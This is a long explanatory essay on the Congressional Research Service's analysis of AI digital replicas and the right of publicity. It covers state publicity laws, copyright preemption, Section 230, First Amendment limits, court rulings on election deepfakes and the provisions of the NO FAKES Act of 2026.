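# The Congressional Research Service on AI Digital Replicas and the Right of Publicity

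## CRS and the state laws that protect a person's identity

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is the research staff of the US Congress. It works only for Congress, serving committees and members of both parties. If it took sides on a pending bill, it would soon be of little use to members on the other side. CRS therefore sets out what Congress could do and what would probably follow, but does not recommend an option, which can frustrate readers who want an answer. It describes its task as examining "all sides of an issue" and presenting "the impact of proposed policy alternatives."

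A Legal Sidebar is a paper by a CRS attorney on one legal question, and is among the shortest things CRS publishes. CRS asks for 1,000 words or less, according to Taylor in *Innovations in Support and Products*. Both sidebars on AI copies of real people are much longer.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024), by Christopher Zirpoli, covers the right, mostly under state law, to stop others from using one's name, image, likeness or voice commercially without permission. CRS's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), by Victoria Killion, covers a new federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. CRS published it on May 20, 2025, the day after the President signed the law. The two attorneys also made a video together, *The Right of Publicity and Artificial Intelligence*, which CRS included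 in a February 12, 2025 list of its AI work, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The Congressional Research Service (2023) published the first version of Zirpoli's sidebar on September 29, 2023, and revised it once, on January 29, 2024. The revision added a word to the opening definition, changing a right against "unauthorized uses" of one's identity to a right against "unauthorized commercial uses." The added word matters because the older law is weakest against fakes that aren't used to sell anything. The January 2024 text was still current as of June 2026, and the November 20, 2026 edition of the product list, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes only this sidebar and the video under the right of publicity. CRS's account of state law is therefore almost three years old, and several states have since changed their laws.

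### The right of publicity, state by state

State laws protecting a person's identity apply most clearly to advertising. If a manufacturer puts a famous athlete's face in a television commercial without her permission, she can sue, and a court can order the manufacturer to pay damages and stop showing the commercial. Whether the law covers other uses depends largely on the state. Some states' laws may cover only advertising. Others cover any use that brings the user a commercial benefit, so a comic book or video game character modeled on a real person can also lead to a lawsuit.

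Sources disagree on how many states recognize the right. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found 35 states recognizing it as of 2020, and puts the number with statutes at 25. California protects the right both by statute and by common law (the law that judges make in deciding cases). Delaware protects it only by common law, and some states that do the same treat it as part of a "right of privacy." An August 2026 post on the law-firm blog Byte Back puts the total at all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Fifteen states are unlikely to have created the right in six years. The higher count probably includes the older privacy claim of misappropriation, which Byte Back discusses together with the publicity statutes. The distinction may not matter much to a living person whose face appears in an advertisement, but it can matter a lot to heirs, since privacy claims traditionally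 end when the person dies.

States also disagree about which parts of a person's identity the law covers. The usual list is name, image, likeness, voice and signature, and some states add "distinctive appearance, gestures, or mannerisms." Courts have gone further, and the Congressional Research Service links to three decisions that lawyers still rely on in arguments. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a cigarette commercial showed a racing driver's distinctive car, but the driver's face was unrecognizable. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement evoked the television hostess Vanna White by showing a robot in a blonde wig and a gown beside a game-show board. In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), a toilet company used the phrase that introduced Johnny Carson on his nightly talk show.

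CRS says the defendants in all three cases were found liable. That's slightly too strong for the first two, where the appeals court held only that the driver and the hostess could take their claims to trial. Still, under all three decisions, a company can exploit someone's identity without using a name or a face. An AI replica usually copies the face or the voice outright, so it is an easier case on this point than the hostess's, which involved a robot in a wig.

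States also differ on whether a person must be famous to sue. Many let anybody sue, while others require an identity with commercial value, which in practice means celebrities. The right lasts 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California and 100 in Oklahoma, and in Tennessee it can last indefinitely if the heirs keep using the identity commercially. In other states the right ends at death or the courts haven't settled the question. If two actors died at home in 2000, one in Virginia and the other in California, Virginia's publicity law has not stopped anyone from making a replica of the first since 2020, but the estate of the second can object until 2070.

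The Virginia family can't usually fix this by suing in California, because courts often apply the law of the state where the person lives, or lived at death (the person's domicile). CRS identifies Indiana as the exception. Its statute allows a suit "regardless of a personality's domicile" over material that reaches Indiana. Nearly everything on television or the internet does, so outsiders may be able to use the statute. CRS's caution in saying "may" seems right, because a defendant with no other tie to Indiana would object.

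### A fake advertisement and a fake song

These laws lead to quite different results for two AI fakes from 2023. The first was an advertisement for a dental plan, and the actor Tom Hanks warned fans that it used an AI version of him without his permission. The second was "Heart on My Sleeve," an AI-generated song that millions of people heard and that sounded as if the rapper Drake were singing it.

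The Hanks advertisement is close to the kind of case the older law was written to cover. California's statute bars the knowing use of another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" for advertising, whether a camera or a computer produced the likeness. Hanks would probably also have a claim for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. He would have to show that the advertisement was likely to confuse consumers into believing that he recommends the dental plan, which shouldn't be hard because it uses his face and voice.

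The Motion Picture Association (2024) cited this advertisement when it told Congress that replicas in product endorsements need no new law. The association represents film studios, which have reasons to want few new limits on depicting real people, but its reading of the law on this example matches CRS's. Law professor Rothman (2024) argued more broadly to a House subcommittee that many laws already address unauthorized uses of a person's identity "regardless of the technology," so a federal law is worth passing only if it improves on them.

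If the advertisement showed an unknown dental patient instead of Hanks, the federal claim would be much weaker. Some courts allow a false endorsement suit only if the public would recognize the person. A federal appeals court in New York took that view in 2021, ruling against models whose photographs strip clubs had used in promotions. The US Copyright Office, which studied digital replicas in 2024, found that most federal courts want evidence that consumers know who the person is, according to Mondaq's *The Elusive Federal Right of Publicity*. State publicity law protects the patient better, at least in the many states where anyone can sue. It often protects Hanks better too, because it doesn't depend on confusion. For example, small print admitting that the actor is a fake might defeat a false endorsement claim, but it wouldn't defeat a publicity claim.

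Apparently AI-generated books went on sale on Amazon under the name of a writer who covers the publishing business. By her account, her first complaint to the company "went nowhere" because she had no trademark in her name and the books copied nothing she had written. Amazon eventually removed them. CRS agrees with her that state publicity law and the Lanham Act might both have applied, but neither is much help to someone who wants a page removed within a week.

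The song "Heart on My Sleeve" is a harder case, partly because publicity laws differ on whether "voice" means only a person's actual voice or also an imitation of it. In the leading case, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency had hired one of Bette Midler's former backup singers to imitate her in a car commercial. The court held that California's statute didn't apply, because the voice in the commercial wasn't Midler's. It still allowed her claim under the state's common law, which it read to forbid deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. *Midler* helps Drake, because a voice model also imitates a singer's voice. But the song wasn't an advertisement, so in a state whose law covers only advertising, Drake would need to find some promotion that used his name or likeness.

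The estate of the comedian George Carlin took roughly that approach in January 2024, when it sued over an AI-generated comedy program that imitated his voice. In its publicity claim, the estate alleged that the makers had used Carlin's name and likeness to promote the program. Drake's false endorsement claim would depend on whether listeners thought the song was his or that he had approved it, and a clear "AI-generated" label would weaken that claim.

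Copyright does little to protect a singer from imitation of his voice. It protects works that someone has recorded or written down, and a voice isn't a work. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from copying the recorded sounds, but anyone may record new sounds that imitate them. YouTube removed "Heart on My Sleeve" after a copyright complaint, but the complaint was about a sample of another recording, not the imitation of Drake. Without the sample, the complaint would have had no basis. Copying recordings to train a model may also infringe copyright, as the Carlin estate claimed when it accused the defendants of copying his routines for that purpose. But that kind of claim belongs to the owner of the recordings, which for a recording artist is often the label.

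### When copyright displaces the state claim

Federal copyright law can also block state right-of-publicity claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, any state-law right that is "equivalent to" the exclusive rights of a copyright owner, such as the rights to copy, perform, distribute and adapt a work. This is meant to keep states from giving one person a veto over a work that federal law gives to another. Photographs are a good example of the problem, because the copyright usually belongs to the photographer rather than the person in the picture.

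Courts have reached different results on whether Section 301 of the Copyright Act bars right of publicity claims, and CRS gives an example of each. In 2017 a court held that the section barred college athletes from suing over the sale of photographs of them, because the seller was selling only the photographs themselves, which copyright covers. Another court let a sports announcer's claim proceed after part of a copyrighted broadcast with his voice was used in a commercial for a video game, because he was objecting to being used to advertise a product. Some commentators think courts apply the section inconsistently, and CRS notes that Congress could amend it.

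Neither fake from 2023 closely resembles the athletes' case. Whoever made the dental advertisement presumably owned no rights in Hanks's films, and the *Midler* court had already reasoned that copyright doesn't cover a voice as such. Preemption becomes a serious threat when the copyright owner makes the replica. A studio that holds thirty years of an actor's footage could argue that a new scene generated from it is just an adaptation of films it owns, and that the actor's publicity claim is an attempt to control it. CRS doesn't analyze this situation, which may be the most important one for performers, and the two decisions above don't settle it.

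Actors have dealt with part of the problem by contract. In December 2023 their union, SAG-AFTRA, approved an agreement under which a studio needs an actor's "clear and conspicuous" consent to create or use a digital replica, with some exceptions. The actor must also have received a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. Consent continues after death unless the actor limited it, and for further uses the studio must get consent from the actor's representative or, failing that, the union. The agreement binds only the studios that signed it, so it doesn't stop anyone else from using an imitation of an actor's voice to sell, for example, a dental plan.

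### Section 230 and the platforms

The person who made a replica may be impossible to find or have no money, so the victim may instead try to sue the website that carried it. Section 230 of the Communications Act generally bars lawsuits that would hold an online service liable for content that somebody else provided. It doesn't protect a service that is itself "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating the content, so whoever made the replica can't use it as a defense. Whether a company can use it when its own AI tool generates a replica is a separate and newer dispute.

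Congress also wrote exceptions, including one for federal criminal law and one that allows suits under "any law pertaining to intellectual property." Courts disagree about whether a state publicity law falls under the second exception. CRS reports the disagreement without naming the cases. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read the phrase to mean only federal intellectual property law. The court reasoned that state laws vary widely and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat the protection Congress meant to provide. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, sued after discovering that a security-camera photograph of her was appearing in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority found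 nothing in the exception that limits it to federal law, and it treated Pennsylvania's publicity statute as intellectual property law because the statute protects the commercial value of a person's identity.

The Third Circuit seems to have the better argument based on the text alone. The exception for crimes specifically mentions federal criminal statutes, while the intellectual property exception covers "any law." The Ninth Circuit's worry is still reasonable, given how much state laws differ. The outcome depends on where the suit is filed. If Hanks sued a social network in California for carrying the dental advertisement, his publicity claim would probably fail at the start, but it could go forward in Philadelphia.

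A false endorsement claim doesn't clearly avoid the problem, even though the Lanham Act is a federal law. CRS notes that courts are split on this too. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a false advertising claim under the same act falls outside the exception unless it involves intellectual property. A platform could try the same argument against an actor whose face isn't a trademark. This may be one reason for the newer tactic of registering voice clips and images of oneself as trademarks, which the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman describes in *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals* (2026).

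### What the states have added since 2024

The Copyright Office published its report on July 31, 2024. It defined a digital replica as a recording or image made or altered digitally "to realistically but falsely depict an individual," as quoted in Authors Alliance's *Some Initial Thoughts on the US Copyright Office Report* (2024). The Office reviewed much the same state and federal laws as Zirpoli had, but it went further than CRS could. According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report*, it judged those laws insufficient and recommended a federal law to protect everyone, famous or not. Authors Alliance, a group that represents writers, was "somewhat skeptical" that a new right would do much good. Congress had not passed such a law by late 2026, although the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved one bill, the NO FAKES Act, in June.

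Meanwhile, by Byte Back's count, eight states have passed laws specifically on AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. The count is approximate because the laws do different things. Some mainly protect performers, celebrities or the dead, while others protect any identifiable person. Tennessee's and New York's laws, for example, differ widely.

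Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 widens the right of publicity. Its definition of "voice" includes a simulation, so it avoids the doubt that *Midler* left about California's statute. It also extends liability beyond the maker of a fake to anyone who distributes software or another tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's likeness or voice without consent. Depending on how courts read "primary purpose," this would seem to cover an app that only turns a user's singing into Drake's, but probably not a general music generator that can be coaxed into sounding like him, since its maker could point to its other uses.

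New York has regulated digital replicas piecemeal. An earlier statute covers replicas of performers, but American Inns of Court (2024), in a teaching script for lawyers, notes that it applies only to dead performers. In December 2025 the governor signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer" in an advertisement. The law defines such a performer as one whom viewers can't recognize as any real person, so it doesn't cover a replica of Hanks. It protects audiences, and perhaps the human actors who would otherwise have had the job, but it doesn't give people a right to sue when someone copies their face. Living New Yorkers must rely for that on the state's older publicity statute, which covers advertising and trade.

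Based on its text, the Tennessee law would give Drake his strongest claim against "Heart on My Sleeve." But he would first have to persuade a court to apply it, and if the court found that his home is in Toronto, the usual domicile rule could lead it to apply Ontario law instead. His claim would also raise substantial First Amendment issues because he would be asking the court to punish someone for releasing a song.

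## How free speech limits the right of publicity

A court enforces a right of publicity by ordering someone to stop publishing something or to pay damages for having published it. Few people object when the publication is a fake dental advertisement, but biographies, films, songs and video games also depict real people, often without their permission. An honest film about a politician would be hard to make if the politician had to approve it. The First Amendment limits private lawsuits over speech as well as prosecutions, because a court's order to pay damages is also an act of government.

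Courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that restrict speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so it usually fails if a less restrictive law would serve that interest. Courts typically apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, to laws restricting commercial speech such as advertising. These laws must directly advance a substantial interest and be no broader than necessary, but courts accept a reasonable fit without requiring the least restrictive option.

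Commercial speech here means only speech that merely proposes a transaction or concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and the audience. A film isn't commercial speech even if it is very profitable, and neither is "Heart on My Sleeve." Some advertising gets no protection at all. The U.S. Copyright Office's report on digital replicas, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), notes that the Supreme Court has allowed restrictions on misleading commercial speech. Whoever made the Hanks advertisement would therefore probably lose before a court reached intermediate scrutiny.

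### From the human cannonball to *The Hurt Locker*

In publicity cases, courts often use special tests they have developed instead of these two. The Congressional Research Service describes four cases with quite different results.

In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment didn't block a performer's publicity claim against a television station that had broadcast his "entire act." The station had filmed Hugo Zacchini being shot from a cannon into a net at an Ohio county fair in 1972, and showed the act, which lasted about 15 seconds, on the news. People who can watch an act at home have less reason to buy a ticket. The Court set out no general test, and CRS found no other right of publicity case that the Court had decided. The ruling is hard to apply to AI imitations such as "Heart on My Sleeve," which was a new song, not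 a recording of anything Drake had performed. But a convincing imitation can also take away a performer's audience.

Lower courts had to work out the remaining limits that free speech places on the right of publicity. In 2001 the California Supreme Court applied the transformative use test to an artist who sold T-shirts with his drawing of the Three Stooges. It ruled against him because he had not added enough creative expression to make the likeness more than an imitation.

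The Ninth Circuit applied the transformative use test in 2013 to a college football video game made by Electronic Arts. CRS doesn't name the case, but its description matches the one known as *Keller*, after the quarterback Sam Keller. Electronic Arts left out the players' names but gave each avatar a real player's jersey number, position, height, weight and home state. Two of the three judges held that the avatars weren't transformative, because the game showed Keller playing college football, which was what had made him known. The third judge wanted to consider the game as a whole, much of which was original.

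On the same day, the same judges ruled for Electronic Arts over a very similar use in *Brown v. Electronic Arts* (2013). Jim Brown, a football star of the 1950s and 1960s, had sued over an avatar of him in a professional football game. His appeal concerned only false endorsement, so the court used a test from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which the dancer Ginger Rogers had sued over a Fellini film called *Ginger and Fred*. Under this artistic relevance test, a creative work may use a person's identity if the use has some artistic relevance to the work and doesn't explicitly mislead people about who made or endorsed it. Brown's likeness was plainly relevant to a game about great football teams, so he lost. The court cautioned that a state-law claim might have come out differently.

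The fourth case, *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), concerned the film *The Hurt Locker*. Jeffrey Sarver disposed of bombs for the US Army in Iraq. A journalist who accompanied his unit wrote a magazine article about him and then the screenplay, and Sarver believed the main character was him. The Ninth Circuit didn't apply the transformative use test because Sarver, unlike the football players, hadn't built up "a marketable performance or identity." It applied strict scrutiny, found no compelling state interest in enforcing his claim, and ruled for the filmmakers.

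| Case | Use of the person | Claim | Test | Free speech defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zacchini* (1977) | News broadcast of a live act | State right of publicity | No general test; the station showed the "entire act" | Failed |
| *Keller* (2013) | Avatar in a college football game | State right of publicity | Transformative use | Failed |
| *Brown* (2013) | Avatar in a professional football game | False endorsement | Artistic relevance | Succeeded |
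| *Sarver* (2016) | Character in a film | State right of publicity | Strict scrutiny | Succeeded |

*Keller* and *Brown* had different outcomes even though the games were similar. The legal explanation is that only the false endorsement claim depends on confusion, and few consumers think that every player in a football game endorses it. This explanation is coherent, but it doesn't help game designers much, because defeating one claim doesn't protect them from the other.

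Oddly, *Sarver* makes it easier for a celebrity than for a private person to overcome a free speech defense, because the celebrity has a marketable identity. An unknown nurse whose replica appears in a film may suffer more from it than a famous actor would, but under *Sarver* her claim would face strict scrutiny. Drake's claim would face the transformative use test, and he would probably do well, since an imitation of a rapper rapping resembles an avatar of a quarterback playing football. The song's maker would answer that the words and music were new.

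### A dog toy and the artistic relevance test

CRS leaves out *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023, three months before the first version of the sidebar. The maker of a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle had relied on the artistic relevance test. The Court held unanimously that the test doesn't apply when a defendant uses someone else's trademark to identify who made the defendant's own product. It declined to decide whether the test is sound in other situations, and three justices wrote separately to express doubts about the test.

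This narrows the test, but *Brown* probably remains good law because Electronic Arts used Brown as part of the game's content and not as its brand. The decision matters more for AI music. If somebody releases a fake song with Drake listed as the artist, his name is used to identify who supposedly made it. A court would then probably not apply the artistic relevance test and would ask the ordinary question of whether listeners are likely to be confused. Someone who released the song under another name and relied only on the voice would have a better defense.

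### AI voices and political deepfakes in court

Recent rulings suggest that judges see a cloned voice sold as a product very differently from a fake in a political message. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (July 2025), two voice-over actors accused a text-to-speech company of cloning their voices without permission. A federal judge in New York let them proceed under the state's older publicity statute, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). The judge reasoned that a voice clone is a recognizable representation of someone's identity. The judge also rejected Lovo's argument that New York's newer provision on replicas of the dead meant living people had no such claim, because the older statute already covered them.

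Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami (2025), in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, see the *Lovo* ruling as a sign that New York's statute can adapt. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) points out that federal trademark and copyright law were less useful to the actors. *Lovo* offers little guidance on the First Amendment because it is an early ruling on whether the actors had stated a valid claim, and the company's main defense to the publicity claim concerned the statute's wording.

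Political deepfakes have produced much more free speech law, and the states have mostly lost. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down a state law against election content that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and would be likely to harm a candidate. The lead plaintiff had made a parody campaign video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The judge agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that had urged New Hampshire voters to stay home. But the law failed strict scrutiny because California had less restrictive options, such as relying on fact-checking, banning only lies about when and where to vote, or leaving injured people to sue for defamation or invasion of privacy.

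A privacy group supporting California compared the state's deepfake law to existing laws against misappropriating a person's likeness, but conceded that California's law "sweeps more broadly." The judge considered the most significant difference from older kinds of claims to be that California let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue over it. That objection wouldn't apply to a right of publicity claim, which only the person depicted, or someone who holds that person's rights, can bring.

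A federal judge in Hawaii struck down a similar law in January 2026, in an opinion quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Hawaii allowed deceptive election advertisements if they carried a label, but videos had to show the label throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The state conceded that much of the speech it restricted was already unprotected defamation, which made the new law look less necessary. The judge also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess whether a fake created a "risk" of harming a candidate's prospects.

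A federal judge also limited enforcement of Montana's deepfake law in September 2026. The law requires disclosures on deepfake campaign material, as Ambarian (2026) reported in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. The judge held that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and wasn't narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her preliminary order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. The order allows the advertisements they were planning for the general election, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*.

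A judge also struck down a companion California law that would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them. The decision rested on Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California has appealed in *Kohls*, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the lead plaintiff's lawyers. The Ninth Circuit apparently hasn't ruled yet. Its decision will also affect Hawaii and Montana, which are in the same circuit.

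These rulings offer some support for a federal right over digital replicas, since the judges preferred lawsuits by injured people to broad bans. But a defendant could argue that if defamation and privacy law make an election law unnecessary, existing publicity law may make a new federal replica law unnecessary too. Rothman's House testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), would support that argument, because she thinks Drake and Hanks both already have "straightforward" state claims.

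### Writing free speech into a federal law

CRS suggests two ways for Congress to reduce the conflict between a federal right of publicity and free speech. Congress could apply the right only to commercial speech, or it could write exceptions into the law, possibly modeled on the fair use defenses in copyright and trademark law. Congress could also protect speech more than the First Amendment requires.

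The simpler option is a federal right of publicity that applies only to commercial speech, which would usually face only intermediate scrutiny. Hanks would have a federal claim, and so would an unknown dental patient if the law protected everyone. Drake would have no claim over the song itself. The law also wouldn't cover the Biden robocalls, or fake pornographic images of high school students that their classmates share for free. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects this limit because the harms "are often personal in nature."

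A fair use exception would let the law cover songs and films while leaving room for parody, criticism and news. In copyright, courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing several factors, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. If a court found a use fair, the person depicted would have no remedy, however much it hurt them. Filmmakers might not know whether a replica was lawful until someone sued.

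The film studios therefore want fixed exceptions. Their association told the Copyright Office that these "are crucial to giving filmmakers clarity" before they spend money on a project. One of its proposed exceptions would cover docudramas, unless the filmmakers meant to pass the replica off as an authentic recording and succeeded. The record industry's association prefers case-by-case balancing, probably because people imitate its members' singers.

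The U.S. Copyright Office favored a balancing test over a broad exception for expressive works, which it worried could make a law "toothless" against voice clones in music and deepfake pornography. Courts would consider factors such as whether the use was commercial, political or deceptive, whether it was labeled, how much harm it did, and whether the user acted in good faith. The Office thinks this test would still allow a remake of *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*, a comedy about time travel, to use replicas of dead historical figures without permission.

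Rothman leans toward specific exceptions that would override state law. She warns Congress to be cautious because courts use at least five approaches to free speech in publicity cases. She says courts broadly agree that the First Amendment doesn't protect taking a person's "entire act" or performance, or using someone's identity in unrelated products and advertising. She would also let musicians work in Drake's style if nobody mistakes the voice for his.

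The Copyright Office's own evidence seems to support Rothman's position. The Office quotes a scholar who calls the existing case law a "dumpster fire," and a new test with six or more factors would again leave much to individual judges. A list of exceptions would be easier to follow, but Congress would have to decide in advance whether to include songs like "Heart on My Sleeve."

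## The NO FAKES Act measured against the questions CRS raised

Zirpoli's sidebar, last revised in January 2024, covered two proposals on digital replicas. The NO FAKES Act of 2023, a discussion draft that four senators circulated in October 2023, would have let people sue anyone who produced, published, distributed or transmitted a replica of their image, voice or likeness without consent. The No AI FRAUD Act, a House bill from January 2024, covered "digital depictions," "digital voice replicas" and "personalized cloning services." The Congressional Research Service described both briefly and spent more space on the choices any federal law would involve: whom to protect, against which uses, for how long after death, and with what effect on state law. It also asked where Congress would get the power to pass such a law.

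The sponsors have rewritten NO FAKES several times since. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, traces four versions from 2023 to 2026. The latest is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4591, which eight Democrats and eight Republicans introduced on May 20. The Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text when it reported the bill on June 24. Most of the changes are small, but a few are important for heirs and game companies.

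### Which people, and which parts of them

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings and images in which the person never performed or appeared, as well as those in which the "fundamental character" of the person's actual performance or appearance has been materially altered.

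The NO FAKES Act is narrower than the state laws in one respect. It wouldn't cover a robot in a blonde wig, because that isn't a highly realistic likeness of Vanna White, or a catchphrase, because that isn't a likeness. The bill doesn't protect names either, so the writer who found AI-generated books on sale under her name would have no claim under it.

In other respects, the NO FAKES Act is much broader. It protects any "human being, living or dead," so someone who isn't famous would have the same kind of federal claim as Tom Hanks. Protection also doesn't depend on where the person lives, so Drake wouldn't have to argue about whether his home is in Toronto.

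Fame still matters in one situation, when an image generator invents a face that resembles a real person. The committee added a clause that protects a publisher if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the real person either hasn't achieved public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value. The clause doesn't protect a publisher whose invented face happens to match a film star's. The clause probably matters less than it seems to, because an ordinary publisher is liable only if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that the material is an unauthorized replica. It would mainly help a publisher after the lookalike had complained in writing.

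### Publishing a replica and selling the tools

CRS raised the option of applying the right only to commercial speech, but the NO FAKES Act covers any unauthorized replica that someone makes available to the public, whether or not anyone earns money from it. Making a replica and keeping it private isn't a violation, although the 2023 draft would have covered production too.

Drake would therefore have a federal claim over "Heart on My Sleeve." His record label could probably sue as well, because the bill gives a claim to companies that have exclusive contracts with recording artists. Disclosing that the song was AI-generated would not be a defense.

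The bill also covers some of the tools. A company is liable for knowingly distributing a product or service that meets any of these descriptions:

- its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorized replicas of a "specifically identified individual";
- it has only limited commercial use apart from that;
- the company, or someone working with it, markets it for that purpose.

Makers of other tools have a safe harbor from liability, even if their customers use the tools to make and publish replicas. But the maker of a general music generator would lose that protection if it advertised the generator as a way to get Drake's voice. The result is close to Tennessee's rule on tools.

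*Fact Check* (2026), by the Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for intellectual property rights, rejects the charge that the bill would stifle innovation. The bill's text seems to support that view for developers of general-purpose models. A more serious problem may be that the tool provision is too narrow. An app that removes the clothes from any photograph a user uploads isn't aimed at an identified person, so its maker could argue that the provision doesn't apply. The user who published the picture would still be liable.

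An injured person can recover actual damages plus the violator's profits, or a fixed amount if that is greater. The fixed amounts for publishing a replica depend on who published it:

| Who is liable | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that didn't | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
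| Any other company or organization | $25,000 per work |

To protect speech, the bill excludes relevant uses in news, public affairs and sports coverage, and in documentaries and historical or biographical works, including partly fictional ones. It also excludes commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, "fleeting or negligible" uses, and relevant advertising for excluded works. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

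Film studios got much of the certainty they had asked for, but a docudrama loses its protection if it creates the false impression that a replica is authentic, whatever the filmmakers intended. The exclusion for satire is also uncertain. It covers replicas "used consistent with the public interest in bona fide" satire, and a judge could read those words as allowing the court to decide whether a joke serves the public.

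The version introduced in May listed video games among the "user uploaded material" that can bring a service under the takedown rules. The committee removed them and excluded anything players create or customize inside a game, so a game company wouldn't have to run a takedown system just because players build characters that look like celebrities. The exclusion doesn't cover characters the company designs. If a publisher released the *Keller* football game today with lifelike avatars, the quarterback would probably have a federal claim, and the publisher would have to argue that an avatar playing football is "biographical."

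### Licenses and heirs

The right would be a form of property, but a living person couldn't sell it or lose it in bankruptcy. They could only license it, for up to 10 years at a time, in a signed agreement with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The actors' union had already won the same wording from the studios. For a child, the limit would be five years, the license would end when the child turned 18, and a court would have to approve it. These rules wouldn't apply to licenses under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas.

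Licensing can benefit performers. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar praised the country singer Randy Travis for using AI in a "positive way," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about performers with little bargaining power. It thinks the limits on licenses are too weak and that the bill "could also undermine the rights of the people it is supposed to protect," as Complete Music Update (2026) reported.

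A new singer might well give a label exclusive control over replicas of her voice to get a first contract. Labels can already ask for this, and the bill's 10-year limit on such licenses is better for her than no limit. But the bill would also back the license with a federal right enforceable against anyone, which would make it more valuable to labels and give them more reason to insist on it.

Under the bill, a new scene that a studio generated from thirty years of an actor's footage would be a digital replica, because the actor never performed it. This would be true even if the studio owned the footage. An exemption lets copyright owners authorize copying, sampling, remixing and remastering, but it doesn't mention new performances. The studio couldn't rely on Section 301 of the Copyright Act either, because that section displaces only state rights and the bill would create a federal one.

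After death the right lasts 10 years, and heirs can renew it for five years at a time until 70 years after the death. For each renewal they must file a notice with the Copyright Office and show authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. The committee made this much easier for performers' heirs by counting the continued commercial availability of a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable as use. An actor's estate would need to do little more than file the notices while the films remained on a streaming service. Most other families would probably lose the right after 10 years.

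The committee also provided for people who died long ago. The estate of an actor dead for at least 10 years could register within 90 days of the law taking effect if it showed public use in the two years before enactment. If the actors' films still sell, the estates of the two who died in 2000 could both hold the federal right until 2070, so the Virginia family would regain protection.

### What would remain of state law

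Congress had two models in existing federal law. The Copyright Act largely displaces state law, which makes the rules uniform. The Lanham Act sets a federal minimum and lets states add to it. CRS noted that both the 2023 draft and the No AI FRAUD Act took the second approach and left other publicity protections in place.

The U.S. Senate bill now preempts some state claims and preserves others. It preempts claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against a digital replica "in an expressive work," but exempts claims "regarding a digital replica" under state statutes or common law that existed on January 2, 2025. It also exempts state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date.

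The NO FAKES Act would leave Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act in force, including its rule on tools. If another state copied the ELVIS Act in 2027, the new law could presumably still apply to a fake dental advertisement but not to a fake song. This is uncertain because the bill doesn't define "expressive work," and some advertisements might qualify.

It is also unclear whether the exemption protects only state laws written for replicas or also older, general publicity laws, such as the New York statute that a judge applied to cloned voices in *Lovo*. The broader reading seems better, since the exemption mentions common law, and judges had made very little law specifically about replicas by January 2025. On that reading, a studio would have to follow dozens of old state laws as well as the new federal one, without the uniformity that some commentators wanted. The federal law would protect companies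 mainly from new state laws, and if Congress keeps the 2025 date, the number of state laws it overrides would grow with each year of delay.

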